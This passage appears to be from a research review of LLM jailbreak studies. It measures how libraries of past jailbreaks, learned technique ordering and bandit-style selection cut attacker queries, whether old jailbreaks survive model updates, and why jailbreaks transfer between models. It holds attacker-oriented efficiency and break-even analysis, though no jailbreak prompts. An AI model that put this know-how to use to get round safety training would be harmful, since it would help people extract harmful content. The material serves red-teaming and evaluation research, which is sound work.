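A researcher can measure what a warm start saves by running the same attack with and without seeds. Suppose two readers want spoilers for the same 100 detective novels from the same chatbot. They write equally well, each may send up to ten messages per novel, and the same judge scores their results. One starts with a folder of messages that worked in the past, and the other starts with nothing. If the first reader needs an average of three messages per novel and the second needs seven, the folder saves four messages per novel, or 400 in all, before subtracting the work of filling it.

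Three of the studies in this section measure parts of this, but none measures all of it. In one, learning which techniques to try first reduced queries by a quarter to a third. In another, the effect of reusing records from a single earlier attack ranged from a cut of more than 90% in queries per success to an increase of about 30%, depending on the attack. None of the three subtracts all the work of finding the material from the savings.

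### What does a fair test require?

The two attacks should differ only in their seeds. They should have the same target, requests, query limit and judge. If a helper model writes the prompts, it should also be the same for both. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system that turns published papers into runnable attacks, keeps scoring separate from the attack so that different attacks can share a judge. But if an attack uses a judge's scores to steer its search, the system treats that scoring as part of the attack. A fair test would also include that scoring in the attack's cost.

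The requests used to build the library shouldn't appear in the test, and the choice of target matters too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a public test suite, forbids testing any model that helped to create or tune its attacks, because those attacks may suit that model unusually well. An attacker can use past results from the target, but a test that allows this shows the saving on a familiar model, not on a newly released one.

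Both attacks also need the same number of tries, because repetition alone can be very effective. If a first attempt works in $M$ out of $N$ runs, the chance that at least one of $T$ independent repeats works is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)^{T}$$

If an attempt works in four runs out of 20, ten independent repeats would succeed at least once 89% of the time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, used this calculation to check an automated attacker that could see which of its earlier attempts had failed. In initial experiments with ten turns, the attacker did no better than independent repeats of its first turn, so experience doesn't always help. A study that allowed extra tries only for the warm start would wrongly credit the seeds with any gain from the extra tries.

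Results should also cover the whole collection, not just its best jailbreak. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the gap between the best and average versions of an attack, divided by the best. If the best of 20 jailbreaks works on 60% of requests and the average one works on 15%, the result is (60 − 15) / 60, or 0.75. A large gap means that the collection is much more useful to an attacker who knows which jailbreak to use, just as FAR.AI's expert did far better than random search in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

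### How much do records of past attacks help?

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, found that starting a search from text that had worked on another request cut the average number of steps from 510 to 64 on Llama 2 7B and raised the success rate from 54% to 68%. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) lists several other papers that found this kind of search highly sensitive to its starting point.

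In *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) built an attack, JailExpert, around records of earlier attacks. Each record holds a request, the jailbreak that worked on it, the technique behind the jailbreak, and counts of later successes and failures. To collect the records, the researchers ran four existing attacks on *JailbreakBench*'s requests against seven models, which produced between 163 and 328 records per model.

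They then tested JailExpert on 110 different requests. It succeeded on 90% of them on average and needed about five queries per success. Among the earlier attacks, ReNeLLM was the most efficient over all seven models, succeeding on 66% of requests with between 13 and 14 queries per success. AutoDAN-Turbo had the highest success rate of that group, at 73%, but needed about 23. These counts include queries spent on requests that never succeeded.

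The attacks had different query limits, which exaggerates some of the differences. JailExpert used at most 20 queries on any request, but in one of the paper's examples of failure, GPTFUZZER stopped after 200 and PAIR after 500. Such long failed searches partly explain why JailExpert looks 67 times as efficient as GPTFUZZER. The earlier attacks also were not cold starts. GPTFUZZER, for example, begins with its 77 templates.

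A closer comparison is between JailExpert, given the records of only one earlier attack, and that same attack run in the usual way. The table averages the results over the five models on which the researchers tested both.

| Earlier attack | Success rate, run as usual | Success rate, JailExpert with its records | Queries per success, run as usual | Queries per success, JailExpert with its records |
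|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 47% | 78% | 23 | 4 |
| GPTFUZZER | 70% | 61% | about 300 | 13 |
| ReNeLLM | 68% | 69% | 11 | 12 |
| CodeChameleon | 50% | 50% | 14 | 18 |

Reusing the records greatly reduced the resources needed for Jailbroken and GPTFUZZER, but increased them slightly for ReNeLLM and by about 30% for CodeChameleon. GPTFUZZER's success rate also fell, probably because JailExpert stops much sooner. The benefit of keeping records therefore depends heavily on how wasteful the original search was.

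Wang and colleagues also tested attacks without records from the target. They attacked three other models using records from Llama 2 7B alone, and then from GPT-4 Turbo alone. On Llama 2 13B, JailExpert succeeded on 94% of requests with the Llama 2 7B records and 99% with the GPT-4 Turbo records, compared with 91% with Llama 2 13B's own records. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 89% with either set, compared with 96% with the model's own records, and needed about four queries per success instead of three. For these models, an attacker could have prepared on one and lost little when moving to another.

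JailExpert still succeeded on most requests when it started with poor records. In two further tests, the researchers filled its library from 30% of the test requests and attacked the other 70%. One test used this small set of records, and the other used records of failed attempts. The paper doesn't say which result belongs to which test, but if the results are listed in the order the tests are described, JailExpert succeeded on 82% of requests with few records and 91% with failed ones, averaged over three models. This compares with 96% when it had the full library and 69% for ReNeLLM. Wang and colleagues suggest that JailExpert makes up for a weak start by adding new successes to its library as it goes.

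Another of their results seems to count against that explanation. When they removed the structured records, JailExpert's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell by more than 60%. But the rest of the system is designed to work from those records, so the version without them is a poor test of a real cold start.

The best-controlled test in the paper changes only the seeds. The researchers ran GPTFUZZER on Llama 2 7B with its original 77 templates, and again with 48 templates taken from its later successes. The newer set was smaller but produced more successes with fewer queries. This is good evidence that newer seeds work better than old ones, although it doesn't show how either set compares with using no seeds.

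### How much is it worth to know what to try first?

*JailbreakSkill* (August 2026) essentially compares two attackers who have the same 16 techniques, only one of whom keeps notes on which ones work. It collected the techniques from papers, code repositories, websites and public datasets, and tried them on eight models with at most ten calls to the target per request.

The notes start empty. After each attempt, the system records the technique, the type of harm and the judge's score. It then favours techniques that have scored well for that type of harm, while still trying some it has rarely used. For comparison, the researchers calculated how well the same techniques would have done in random order. They also ran four other attacks, and the table shows the two strongest.

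| Method | Success, AdvBench | Calls per request, AdvBench | Success, HarmBench | Calls per request, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 techniques, learned order | 72.0% | 4.14 | 68.1% | 4.63 |
| 16 techniques, random order | 63.9% | 5.98 | 60.7% | 6.24 |
| TAP | 70.9% | 5.60 | 54.6% | 6.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 59.1% | 5.84 | 53.6% | 6.26 |

The first two rows use the same techniques, so comparing them isolates the effect of the notes. Learning the order raised the success rate by seven or eight percentage points and saved 1.84 calls per request on AdvBench and 1.61 on HarmBench. The system took its notes during the test itself, so these savings already account for the calls it used to learn. An attacker who downloaded finished notes for the same model would probably save more.

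Comparing random order with TAP, in which a helper model writes and revises its own prompts, is a better way to judge the value of the techniques without the notes. Random order did seven points worse than TAP on AdvBench and six points better on HarmBench. A collection of known techniques therefore gave no consistent advantage to an attacker who didn't know which ones to use. TAP might also have done better with a stronger helper, since all the attacks used a small one with 7 billion parameters.

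The library reduced calls to the helper and the judge much more than calls to the target. Counting all three, the learned order needed between 11 and 12 model calls per request, while TAP needed about 51. Most of the difference comes from the small helper model, whose calls are cheap, so the saving in money would be proportionally smaller.

The notes helped least on GPT-5.4, the hardest model to break. On AdvBench, they cut the calls needed from 3.51 to 1.71 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only from 9.53 to 9.12 for GPT-5.4. The order of attempts makes little difference when almost all of them fail. On the same benchmark, at least one of the other attacks beat the learned order on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP succeeded on 66.5% of requests and the learned order on 41.9%.

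Having several techniques still helps, because they work on different requests. The best single technique for each model and benchmark worked on 54.0% of requests overall, while at least one of the 16 techniques worked on 72.6%. The technique with the highest average success rate never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the AdvBench test.

The researchers then grouped the requests for which every attempt had failed on five of the models, had a language model work out what had gone wrong, and created new techniques in response. On GPT-5.4, the success rate on AdvBench rose from 13.9% to 62.5%. The limit also rose from ten calls to 30, but that alone can't easily explain the gain, since TAP only went from 19.6% to 28.5% with the same increase. Across all five models, however, TAP remained slightly ahead on AdvBench, with 75.1% against 74.2%.

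### How does an attacker learn which jailbreak to use?

An attacker with 16 techniques can try most of them on every request, but with 70 that becomes expensive. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (June 2026) studies how someone with no expertise could choose from a long list of known jailbreaks. It treats the choice as a "bandit problem", named after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different rates, and can only learn the rates by playing.

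On each play, the gambler can explore by trying a machine that might be better, or exploit by playing the one that has paid best so far. Too much exploring wastes money on bad machines, while too little can leave the gambler stuck with a machine that paid well early on only by luck.

The same is true of the letters. Suppose one letter works on 60% of novels and another on 40%. After five tries each, the weaker letter will do at least as well as the better one about 37% of the time. After 50 tries each, that chance falls to about 3%, but the reader has used 100 messages. Testing 70 letters 50 times each would take 3,500 messages.

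Bandit algorithms reduce the number of queries needed by trying every jailbreak a little, then gradually giving more of the remaining tries to whatever seems to work. The researchers trained several algorithms on 9,036 requests, with one jailbreak per request, and then tested them on 1,239 others. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every training request would have taken more than 630,000 queries per model.

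Across 15 open models, Thompson sampling, the best of these algorithms, improved the single-try success rate by 37% over picking a jailbreak uniformly at random, and another, EXP3, improved it by 27%. It's unclear from the paper whether these are percentage points, but its other figures are consistent with that. If they are, random choice succeeded a little under half the time and Thompson sampling about 85% of the time.

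The models answered about 44% of the plain requests, so random choice was barely better than using no jailbreak. A long list of jailbreaks can therefore be nearly useless without information about which ones work. Some jailbreaks made success less likely. When the researchers kept only the ten worst, random choice succeeded about 20% of the time, while several of the algorithms still reached about 50%.

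The best jailbreak also depends on the model. One jailbreak succeeded 73% of the time on average across the 15 models, but only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. A published ranking of average success rates would have misled anyone attacking that model, but Thompson sampling found better options and reached 49%.

The topic mattered much less. The researchers divided the requests into six domains, including finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. They let the algorithms practise on five and tested them on the sixth, then repeated this for each domain. The average success rate differed by at most about 6% from the rate with practice on all six. With Thompson sampling, the average ranged from 81.8% for healthcare to 87.6% for finance. An attacker could therefore practise on one kind of request and use the results for another, at least against these models.

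Good notes helped less when the attacker had more tries. With five different jailbreaks per request, the strongest results averaged 97%, and the gap between learned and random choice was smaller than with one jailbreak. Notes help most when an attacker can make only a few attempts, perhaps because the developer bans accounts after repeated refusals.

A simpler attacker could use the same 9,000 or so queries to try all 70 jailbreaks on about 129 practice requests, then use only the most successful one. The paper shows that this can fail badly, with a success rate of 5.1% against 67.2% for Thompson sampling, but that test used an order of requests chosen to mislead the simpler method. The paper doesn't report how the simpler method does on an ordinary random sample, where its success rate might be much closer to that of Thompson sampling.

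### When does a library pay for itself?

If building a library costs $L$ queries and it saves $s$ queries per request, it pays for itself after

$$n=\frac{L}{s}$$

requests. A library that costs 10,000 queries and saves 20 per request breaks even after 500. If 100 people share it, they reach that point together after five requests each. Anyone who downloads it for free benefits from the first request.

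In the closest comparisons among the published tests, a warm start saved fewer than 20 queries per request. *JailbreakSkill* saved 1.6 to 1.8 calls per request by learning the order. At that rate, a separate library that took 10,000 queries to build would save that many only after roughly 5,400 to 6,200 requests.

The bandit study's practice phase used 9,036 queries per model. If repeated tries were independent, random choice would need about 2.1 queries per success and Thompson sampling about 1.2. Thompson sampling would therefore save about 0.9 queries per success, and an attacker would need about 10,000 successes to make up for the practice queries. An attacker who also wanted answers to the practice requests would break even sooner, because many of those attempts succeeded.

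Wang and colleagues don't count the queries used to fill JailExpert's library. If the four earlier attacks used as many queries per request then as they did in the main test, filling the library took roughly 22,000 to 30,000 queries for each target model, most of them from GPTFUZZER. JailExpert saves about 8.5 queries per success compared with ReNeLLM, so a lone attacker would need around 3,000 successes to offset those queries, and few people with a single harmful goal would make that many requests.

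These estimates suggest that most individual attackers would save queries by using someone else's large library, but not by building their own. They assume that the library keeps working. If the developer blocks the seeds in the 10,000-query example after 300 requests, the builder has saved only 6,000 queries, 4,000 fewer than the library took to build.

### How far can these savings be trusted?

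The clearest limit of these tests is their choice of target models. JailExpert's seven models include Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are several generations old. The bandit study used open models with at most 120 billion parameters. When it applied what EXP3 had learned on Llama 3.1 8B to Grok, a commercial system, the success rate was only 21%, and results varied with the settings and even the time of day. *JailbreakSkill* tested the most recent models, and its notes saved the least on GPT-5.4, which newer models have also overtaken.

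Popular benchmarks may also overstate how much a warm start saves. AdvBench contains many near-copies, so a technique that works on one request will often work on others. This makes notes taken early in a test look more useful than they would be for an attacker with varied requests. *JailbreakSkill* used all 520 AdvBench requests, and its notes saved slightly more there than on HarmBench, where near-copies are rarer. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using a reduced set of 50 requests.

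A lenient judge can make savings appear where there are none, because a search stops as soon as the judge reports a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges, most of them running on the same language model, on the same human-labelled answers. On the harder of two datasets, about 35% of the answers that the *JailbreakBench* judge marked as successes were failures according to the human labels. The most accurate judge, JADES, wrongly marked 3.9% of failed answers as successes on that dataset and 5.8% on the other.

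Even small error rates add up over many attempts. If the error rate is 5.8% and errors are independent, the judge would wrongly report at least one success in about 45% of searches where all ten attempts failed. JailExpert and *JailbreakSkill* guard against this by counting only the top score on a five-point scale as a success. The bandit study's judge agreed with reference labels about 94% of the time, so part of the study's 97% success rate with five tries may be due to false alarms.

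Notes can make this problem worse. In *JailbreakSkill* and the bandit study, the same judge determines which techniques look promising and whether the attack succeeded. If the judge tends to mistake a technique's failures for successes, the system will learn to use that technique more often. Choosing techniques at random doesn't have this bias, so some of the measured advantage of learning could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Scoring the final answers with a different judge, or having people check a sample from both attacks, would show how much of the advantage does.

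The missing cold start is harder to fix. A researcher can remove the seeds, but the helper model that writes the prompts was probably trained on text about jailbreaks. TAP uses no library, yet its helper may already be able to produce many of the techniques in one. An automated attack without human seeds can therefore still benefit from earlier published work, so comparing it with a warm start would understate the total savings from that work. The comparison would still help measure how much one more public collection helps an attacker who already has a capable language model.

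## Do old jailbreaks still work on new model versions?

A jailbreak collection saves an attacker effort only while something in it still works. Researchers can check this with a replay, sending the same attacks to an older and a newer version of a model and comparing the success rates. In most replays so far, the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks stopped working within a version or two, while attacks that search for new wording held up better. But some newer models were easier to jailbreak than the ones they replaced.

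Old jailbreaks are still rarely rerun on new model versions. One reason, according to *Jailbreak Foundry*, is that adding each new attack to a test suite often takes manual work. As a result, few teams have an up-to-date set of attacks to run on every release.

### What happened to the early ChatGPT jailbreaks?

In 2023, OpenAI kept several dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 available, so researchers could compare old and new versions of ChatGPT's model. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from the 11 major communities in their collection on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. They also tested 129 jailbreaks from smaller communities. They counted an attempt as successful if the reply answered the question.

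| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Plain questions | Major communities, average | Major communities, best prompt | Smaller communities, average | Smaller communities, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The June update made little difference. On the November snapshot, about 71% of the prompts from the major communities worked less than 10% of the time, but three from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time. On average, the jailbreaks now did much worse than asking the question directly. Direct questions did well partly because many of them concerned topics such as financial advice and political campaigning, which the model often discussed freely.

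Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the prompts that had stopped working. The model still refused, so it was reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against these prompts. If so, the safeguard depended heavily on exact wording. Light automatic rewording raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt reached 86%. On average, a prompt needed seven to ten new versions before one beat the original.

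In January 2024, Takemoto (*All in How You Ask for It*) tested the same three snapshots on the same 390 questions. Takemoto tried each question with 24 fixed prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate fell from 77% on the March snapshot to 66% on the June one and 51% on the November one. An automated method that rewrote each question for the model under attack, with up to 25 attempts, had a success rate above 80% on all three.

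Takemoto's 51% and Shen and colleagues' 10% are compatible, because Takemoto counted the questions that at least one of 24 prompts got the model to answer, while Shen and colleagues averaged the success rates of single prompts. If 24 prompts each worked 10% of the time, independently, at least one would work on about 92% of questions. Takemoto's figure is much lower, which suggests that the prompts tended to succeed on the same easy questions. The two studies also seem to have judged answers differently. On the November snapshot, Takemoto asked each plain question up to 25 times and counted answers to only 34% of them, while Shen and colleagues counted answers in 42% of single attempts.

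### Do attacks that search again last longer?

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *JailbreakRadar*, repeated its attacks every two weeks in early 2024, using 160 questions and GPT-4 as the judge. After the GPT-3.5 name began to point to a newer snapshot on 16 February, every attack except PAIR became less effective. Human-written prompts lost most of their effect, as did most attacks that encode or translate the request. GPTFUZZER, PAIR and TAP, which search for new wording, were relatively steady.

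The GPT-4 snapshot stayed the same throughout, and nearly all the attacks on it remained about as effective as before. This suggests that jailbreaks become less effective when the developer changes something, rather than simply with age.

Chu and colleagues also tested three successive small Llama models, which lets us compare versions in another family. LAA, in the last row, starts from a known template and searches at random for text to add to it.

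| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Three prompts written by people | 13–20% | 0–2% | 0% |
| GPTFUZZER | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| LAA | 88% | 88% | 55% |

The human-written prompts were already weak on Llama 2 and almost useless on Llama 3. Success rates for PAIR and TAP held much steadier, but on Llama 3.1 they were only slightly higher than for plain questions, so that steadiness is weak evidence that the techniques still helped. LAA still beat plain questions by 16 percentage points on the newest model, which is better evidence that an old seed can help a new search.

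A jailbreak seed that still works on a new model can fail against a filter. When Chu and colleagues put a small detection model called Prompt-Guard in front of the target models, the average success rate of the three human-written prompts fell to about zero. The success rate of GPTFUZZER, which builds on prompts like these, fell from 55% to 1%. TAP, which doesn't need jailbreak seeds, still succeeded 59% of the time.

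These results may overstate the success of attacks that rewrite requests. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such attacks often drift from the original question, so the model willingly answers a different one. They used GPT-4o mini to apply JailbreakRadar's judging method to 330 answers that were not outright refusals. Only 24% of the answers it marked as successes were real successes. For JailbreakRadar itself, Chu and colleagues used GPT-4, a stronger judge that agreed with human labels on about 95% of a broader sample, so their error rate was probably lower.

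### What do replays on newer models show?

Huang and colleagues also ran the broadest recent comparison. They tried 11 published attack methods with 60 harmful questions on four Llama and eight GPT models, and scored the responses with their own, more accurate judge. Success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a family. They published the rates for each model only as a heat map, so the size of the fall is less clear than its direction. Some small models resisted attacks because they couldn't follow complicated instructions.

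*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) more directly separates reusing exact prompts from reusing techniques. It covers four generations of Google's open Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. For each generation, an automated search combined the same six kinds of strategy with the same six kinds of encoding, and kept the best attack it found for each combination and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model, then replayed the finished attacks on the other three generations.

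Attacks succeeded between 12% and 34% of the time on the model they were found on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on other generations. On Gemma 4, attacks from a new search succeeded 12.3% of the time, while attacks from the three older models succeeded between 1.4% and 2.8% of the time. Plain requests succeeded 4.6% of the time, so the old attacks appear to have been no help. The mix of requests varied between tests, so small differences mean little.

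So the same ingredients were still useful on Gemma 4 when the search recombined them, even though the finished prompts were not. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the search kept whatever its judge, a small Llama model, scored highly, and this favours answers that the judge wrongly labels harmful. A larger model agreed with 34 of the 46 harmful labels that Mitra checked.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of prompt injection, supports a similar conclusion. It analysed a game in which players attack one another's defences. After a successful attack, the exact winning text worked against the victim 86% of the time until the victim changed its defence, and 36% afterwards. Other attacks from the same family also became less effective. Where a comparison was possible, their success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the victim than against other defenders. The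 figure for families subtracts the change seen against other defenders, but the figures for exact text don't, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much longer a family lasts than an exact text.

There is fairly strong evidence, from several model families and research groups, that famous jailbreak prompts work less well on newer models when reused word for word. The evidence that techniques last longer is weaker, because most of it compares fixed prompts with automated searches, which may succeed by finding a new technique instead of reviving an old one. Shen and colleagues' rewording test avoids this problem because it kept each prompt's basic idea, but it covers only one update, in 2023.

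### Can a newer version be easier to jailbreak?

Old prompts can also become more effective. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 26 professional testers write 726 prompts, half of them with images, and then sent the prompts to two generations of four model families. Human raters scored every answer for harm.

| Older and newer model | Success rate, older | Success rate, newer |
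|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, which probably explains part of the rise. GPT's whole increase came from prompts with images, where the rate rose from 9% to 27%, while the rate for text prompts fell from 30% to 26%. These figures come from the paper's appendix table, but the main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Both sets of figures show an overall rise for GPT and Claude, but they differ on its size and on whether text prompts became more or less effective against GPT.

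These prompts also differ from a public collection because the testers wrote them for the study. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had less opportunity to block them than to block a jailbreak that thousands of people had shared. The decline in 2023 may reflect how developers respond to famous prompts more than how long an unknown prompt lasts.

Gemma 3 was also easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2. New searches succeeded 34% of the time on Gemma 3 and 19% on Gemma 2, and every run on Gemma 3 did better than every run on Gemma 2. Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, but plain requests also succeeded more often on Gemma 3, at 11.3% compared with 5.2%. Gemma 3 was the first of the four models to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this redesign disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest of the four to jailbreak, so any such damage did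 not last.

The most recent regression is in Anthropic's Claude models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges agreed that the answer was harmful. Static templates were the weakest kind of attack on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A persuasion attack, which sends one message and doesn't use the reply, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, an 18-fold increase. TAP's success rate rose from 5.02% to 8.75%. An attacker who gave up on persuasion after testing Fable 5 would have missed its higher success rate on the next version.

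*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, cites earlier research in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently improve resistance to attack. Failed jailbreaks may therefore be worth recording, because a later update can make one of them work.

### Why can a replay be misleading?

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so a replay may not compare two known versions as intended. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chu and colleagues also saw small changes in attack success on GPT-3.5 after the February switch, although the version name stayed the same.

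A model may change even if its name includes a date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 to evaluate other models' work. An effect that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 appeared in none of the eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, though it is only one case and did not involve jailbreaks. Researchers often use GPT models as judges, so a silent update could change the judge partway through a replay.

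When an old jailbreak fails on a new model, a researcher who sees only the final refusal can't easily tell whether the model resisted it or a separate filter blocked it. If a filter blocked the prompt in the ChatGPT app, an attacker might still get it to work on the same model somewhere without the filter. Developers can also retrain filters as the jailbreaks in use change, a problem that *JailbreaksOverTime* studies.

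Developers may also train a model on the prompts that researchers later use to test it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared pairs of models that shared an original training run but had different safety data. Jailbreaks written by people tended to work on both models or neither, with a correlation of about 0.90, but the correlation was only about 0.31 for prompts from WildJailbreak. One likely explanation is that one model's safety data contained examples similar to WildJailbreak, which developers can train on, and the other's did not. A new version that does well on WildJailbreak might therefore have learned that dataset's style without becoming much harder to jailbreak in other ways. A new pretraining run can also change which prompts work, so replaying old prompts on two commercial versions rarely isolates the cause of a difference.

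Research on a model's weaknesses can prompt its developer to fix them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between March and June 2025, would try to persuade people to do harmful things. In two of the most extreme categories, the newest version tried about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones. According to the paper, part of this improvement was due to its own findings. The tests used plain requests, not jailbreaks, but a developer that learns of a jailbreak test could respond the same way.

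Jailbreaks can also seem to stop working because of chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each prompt ten times on the same model, and nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score. Suppose a collector tries 100 prompts that each work half the time, and keeps the 50 that succeed. If another researcher tries those 50 once each on the same model, about 25 will work, so half of the collection will seem to have expired.

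Averages over many questions, like those of Shen and colleagues, largely avoid this problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers record the judge's version and report how much results vary across repeats of the whole test. If this information is missing, it advises treating a difference in success rates as a description of one test, not an established result.

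### What is a decayed collection worth?

An old collection can be worth trying even if nearly everything in it has stopped working. Suppose an attacker has 100 old seeds and tries each of them once. If none works, the attacker starts cold, which takes another 6,000 attempts on average. If $q$ is the chance that at least one seed works, the expected number of attempts is

$$100 + (1-q)\times 6{,}000$$

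If the chance $q$ that a seed works is 50%, the attacker needs 3,100 attempts on average, about half the 6,000 needed when starting cold. If $q$ is 5%, the average is 5,800, which is still 200 fewer. When $q$ is below about 1.7% (the 100 attempts used to try the old seeds, divided by 6,000), trying them wastes more attempts than it saves.

The 1.7% is the chance that at least one seed in the collection works, not that any given seed does. If each of the 100 seeds had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 63%, and the expected number of attempts would be about 2,300. But public collections contain many variations on the same few ideas. If the 100 seeds belonged to five families, and each family either worked as a whole or failed as a whole, the chance of success would be only about 5%, and the expected number of attempts would rise to about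 5,800. The attacker could reduce this slightly by trying only one seed from each family.

The average success rate of a collection is therefore a poor guide to its value. On the November 2023 snapshot, the 129 prompts from smaller communities worked only 16% of the time on average, but three of them worked on more than 80% of attempts. Someone who tried them in random order would reach one of those three after about 33 prompts on average, so the collection was still an excellent starting point despite the large fall in its average success rate.

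The calculation also depends on how hard the target is to break without seeds. If a cold start took only 200 attempts, the 100 old seeds would together need a 50% chance of success to be worth trying. If it took fewer than 100, trying them all first could never save attempts. Old collections should therefore matter most for well-defended models, where a cold start takes many attempts, but old prompts are also least likely to work on those models.

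The formula leaves out the risk of a ban, which is probably higher with famous prompts. But old prompts may still be useful seeds even when none of them works word for word. In Shen and colleagues' test, rewording the prompts recovered part of the lost success rate, so an attacker could save attempts by editing old prompts.

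## Why do some jailbreaks carry over between models?

An attacker can reuse an old jailbreak on a new model only if it transfers, meaning it works on a model other than the one it was found on. Suppose two chatbots name the murderer in reply to the same letter. They might process the letter in similar ways internally, they might have learned from much the same text, or their developers might have used similar examples to teach them to refuse. If the letter works on only one of them, it may depend on a quirk of that chatbot.

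These causes are hard to separate because models that share one trait usually share others. Two research groups tried to separate them by training models for that purpose.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored how much each answer helped with the harmful request, from 0 to 1.

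A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. It counts as a success on a second model if at least one of its ten answers there scores 0.5 or more. A prompt that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals on the second model therefore counts as a success, even though its strength there is only 0.1.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal numbers each model computed. For each prompt, they made one list per model of the 100 other prompts with the closest numbers. The similarity of the models is the number of prompts the two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the two lists share 50 prompts every time, they contain 150 different prompts in total, so the similarity is 50 / 150, or about 0.33.

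The researchers then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their score is the chance that a random prompt that worked on the second model was stronger on the first than a random prompt that failed on the second. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. No pair of very similar models had a low score, but dissimilar pairs had both high and low ones. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation between similarity and score loose. It was tighter among the six of the 20 models with at least 14 billion parameters, but those six form only 15 pairs.

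The score measures how useful one model's results are for deciding what to try first on another, which is also what attackers use their notes for. It can be high even if few jailbreaks transfer. If only 20 of the 10,329 prompts worked on the second model, but those 20 had been the strongest on the first, the score would be almost 1.

Models from the same family were more similar internally, but they also often share training data, so the correlation can't show that similar internals cause transfer. An audience member at Angell's talk raised another problem. A model would process harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after its safety training, but it would refuse far more often afterward.

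### Does making two models more alike help?

To test for a cause, Angell and colleagues trained a surrogate model to imitate a target model's answers to harmless questions, without showing it any of the target's answers to harmful requests. They did this for three pairs of models from different families, and similarity rose in all three. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B.

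After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate succeeded more often on the target, whether they came from the original 10,329 prompts or were new attacks built against the surrogate. The gains were larger for the larger models. Since the surrogate had learned only from harmless answers, these results are evidence that similar internals help jailbreaks transfer, and better evidence than the correlation.

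But the transfer rate is measured only on prompts that work on the surrogate, and the training can change which prompts those are. Suppose 1,000 prompts work on the original surrogate and 200 of them also work on the target, a transfer rate of 20%. If only 500 prompts work on the trained surrogate and 150 of them also work on the target, the rate rises to 30% even though fewer jailbreaks transfer.

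Angell described a case in which a surrogate did become harder to break. One well-known role-playing jailbreak worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen learned to imitate Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse that jailbreak too. Qwen had become a better surrogate for Llama, partly by copying its resistance.

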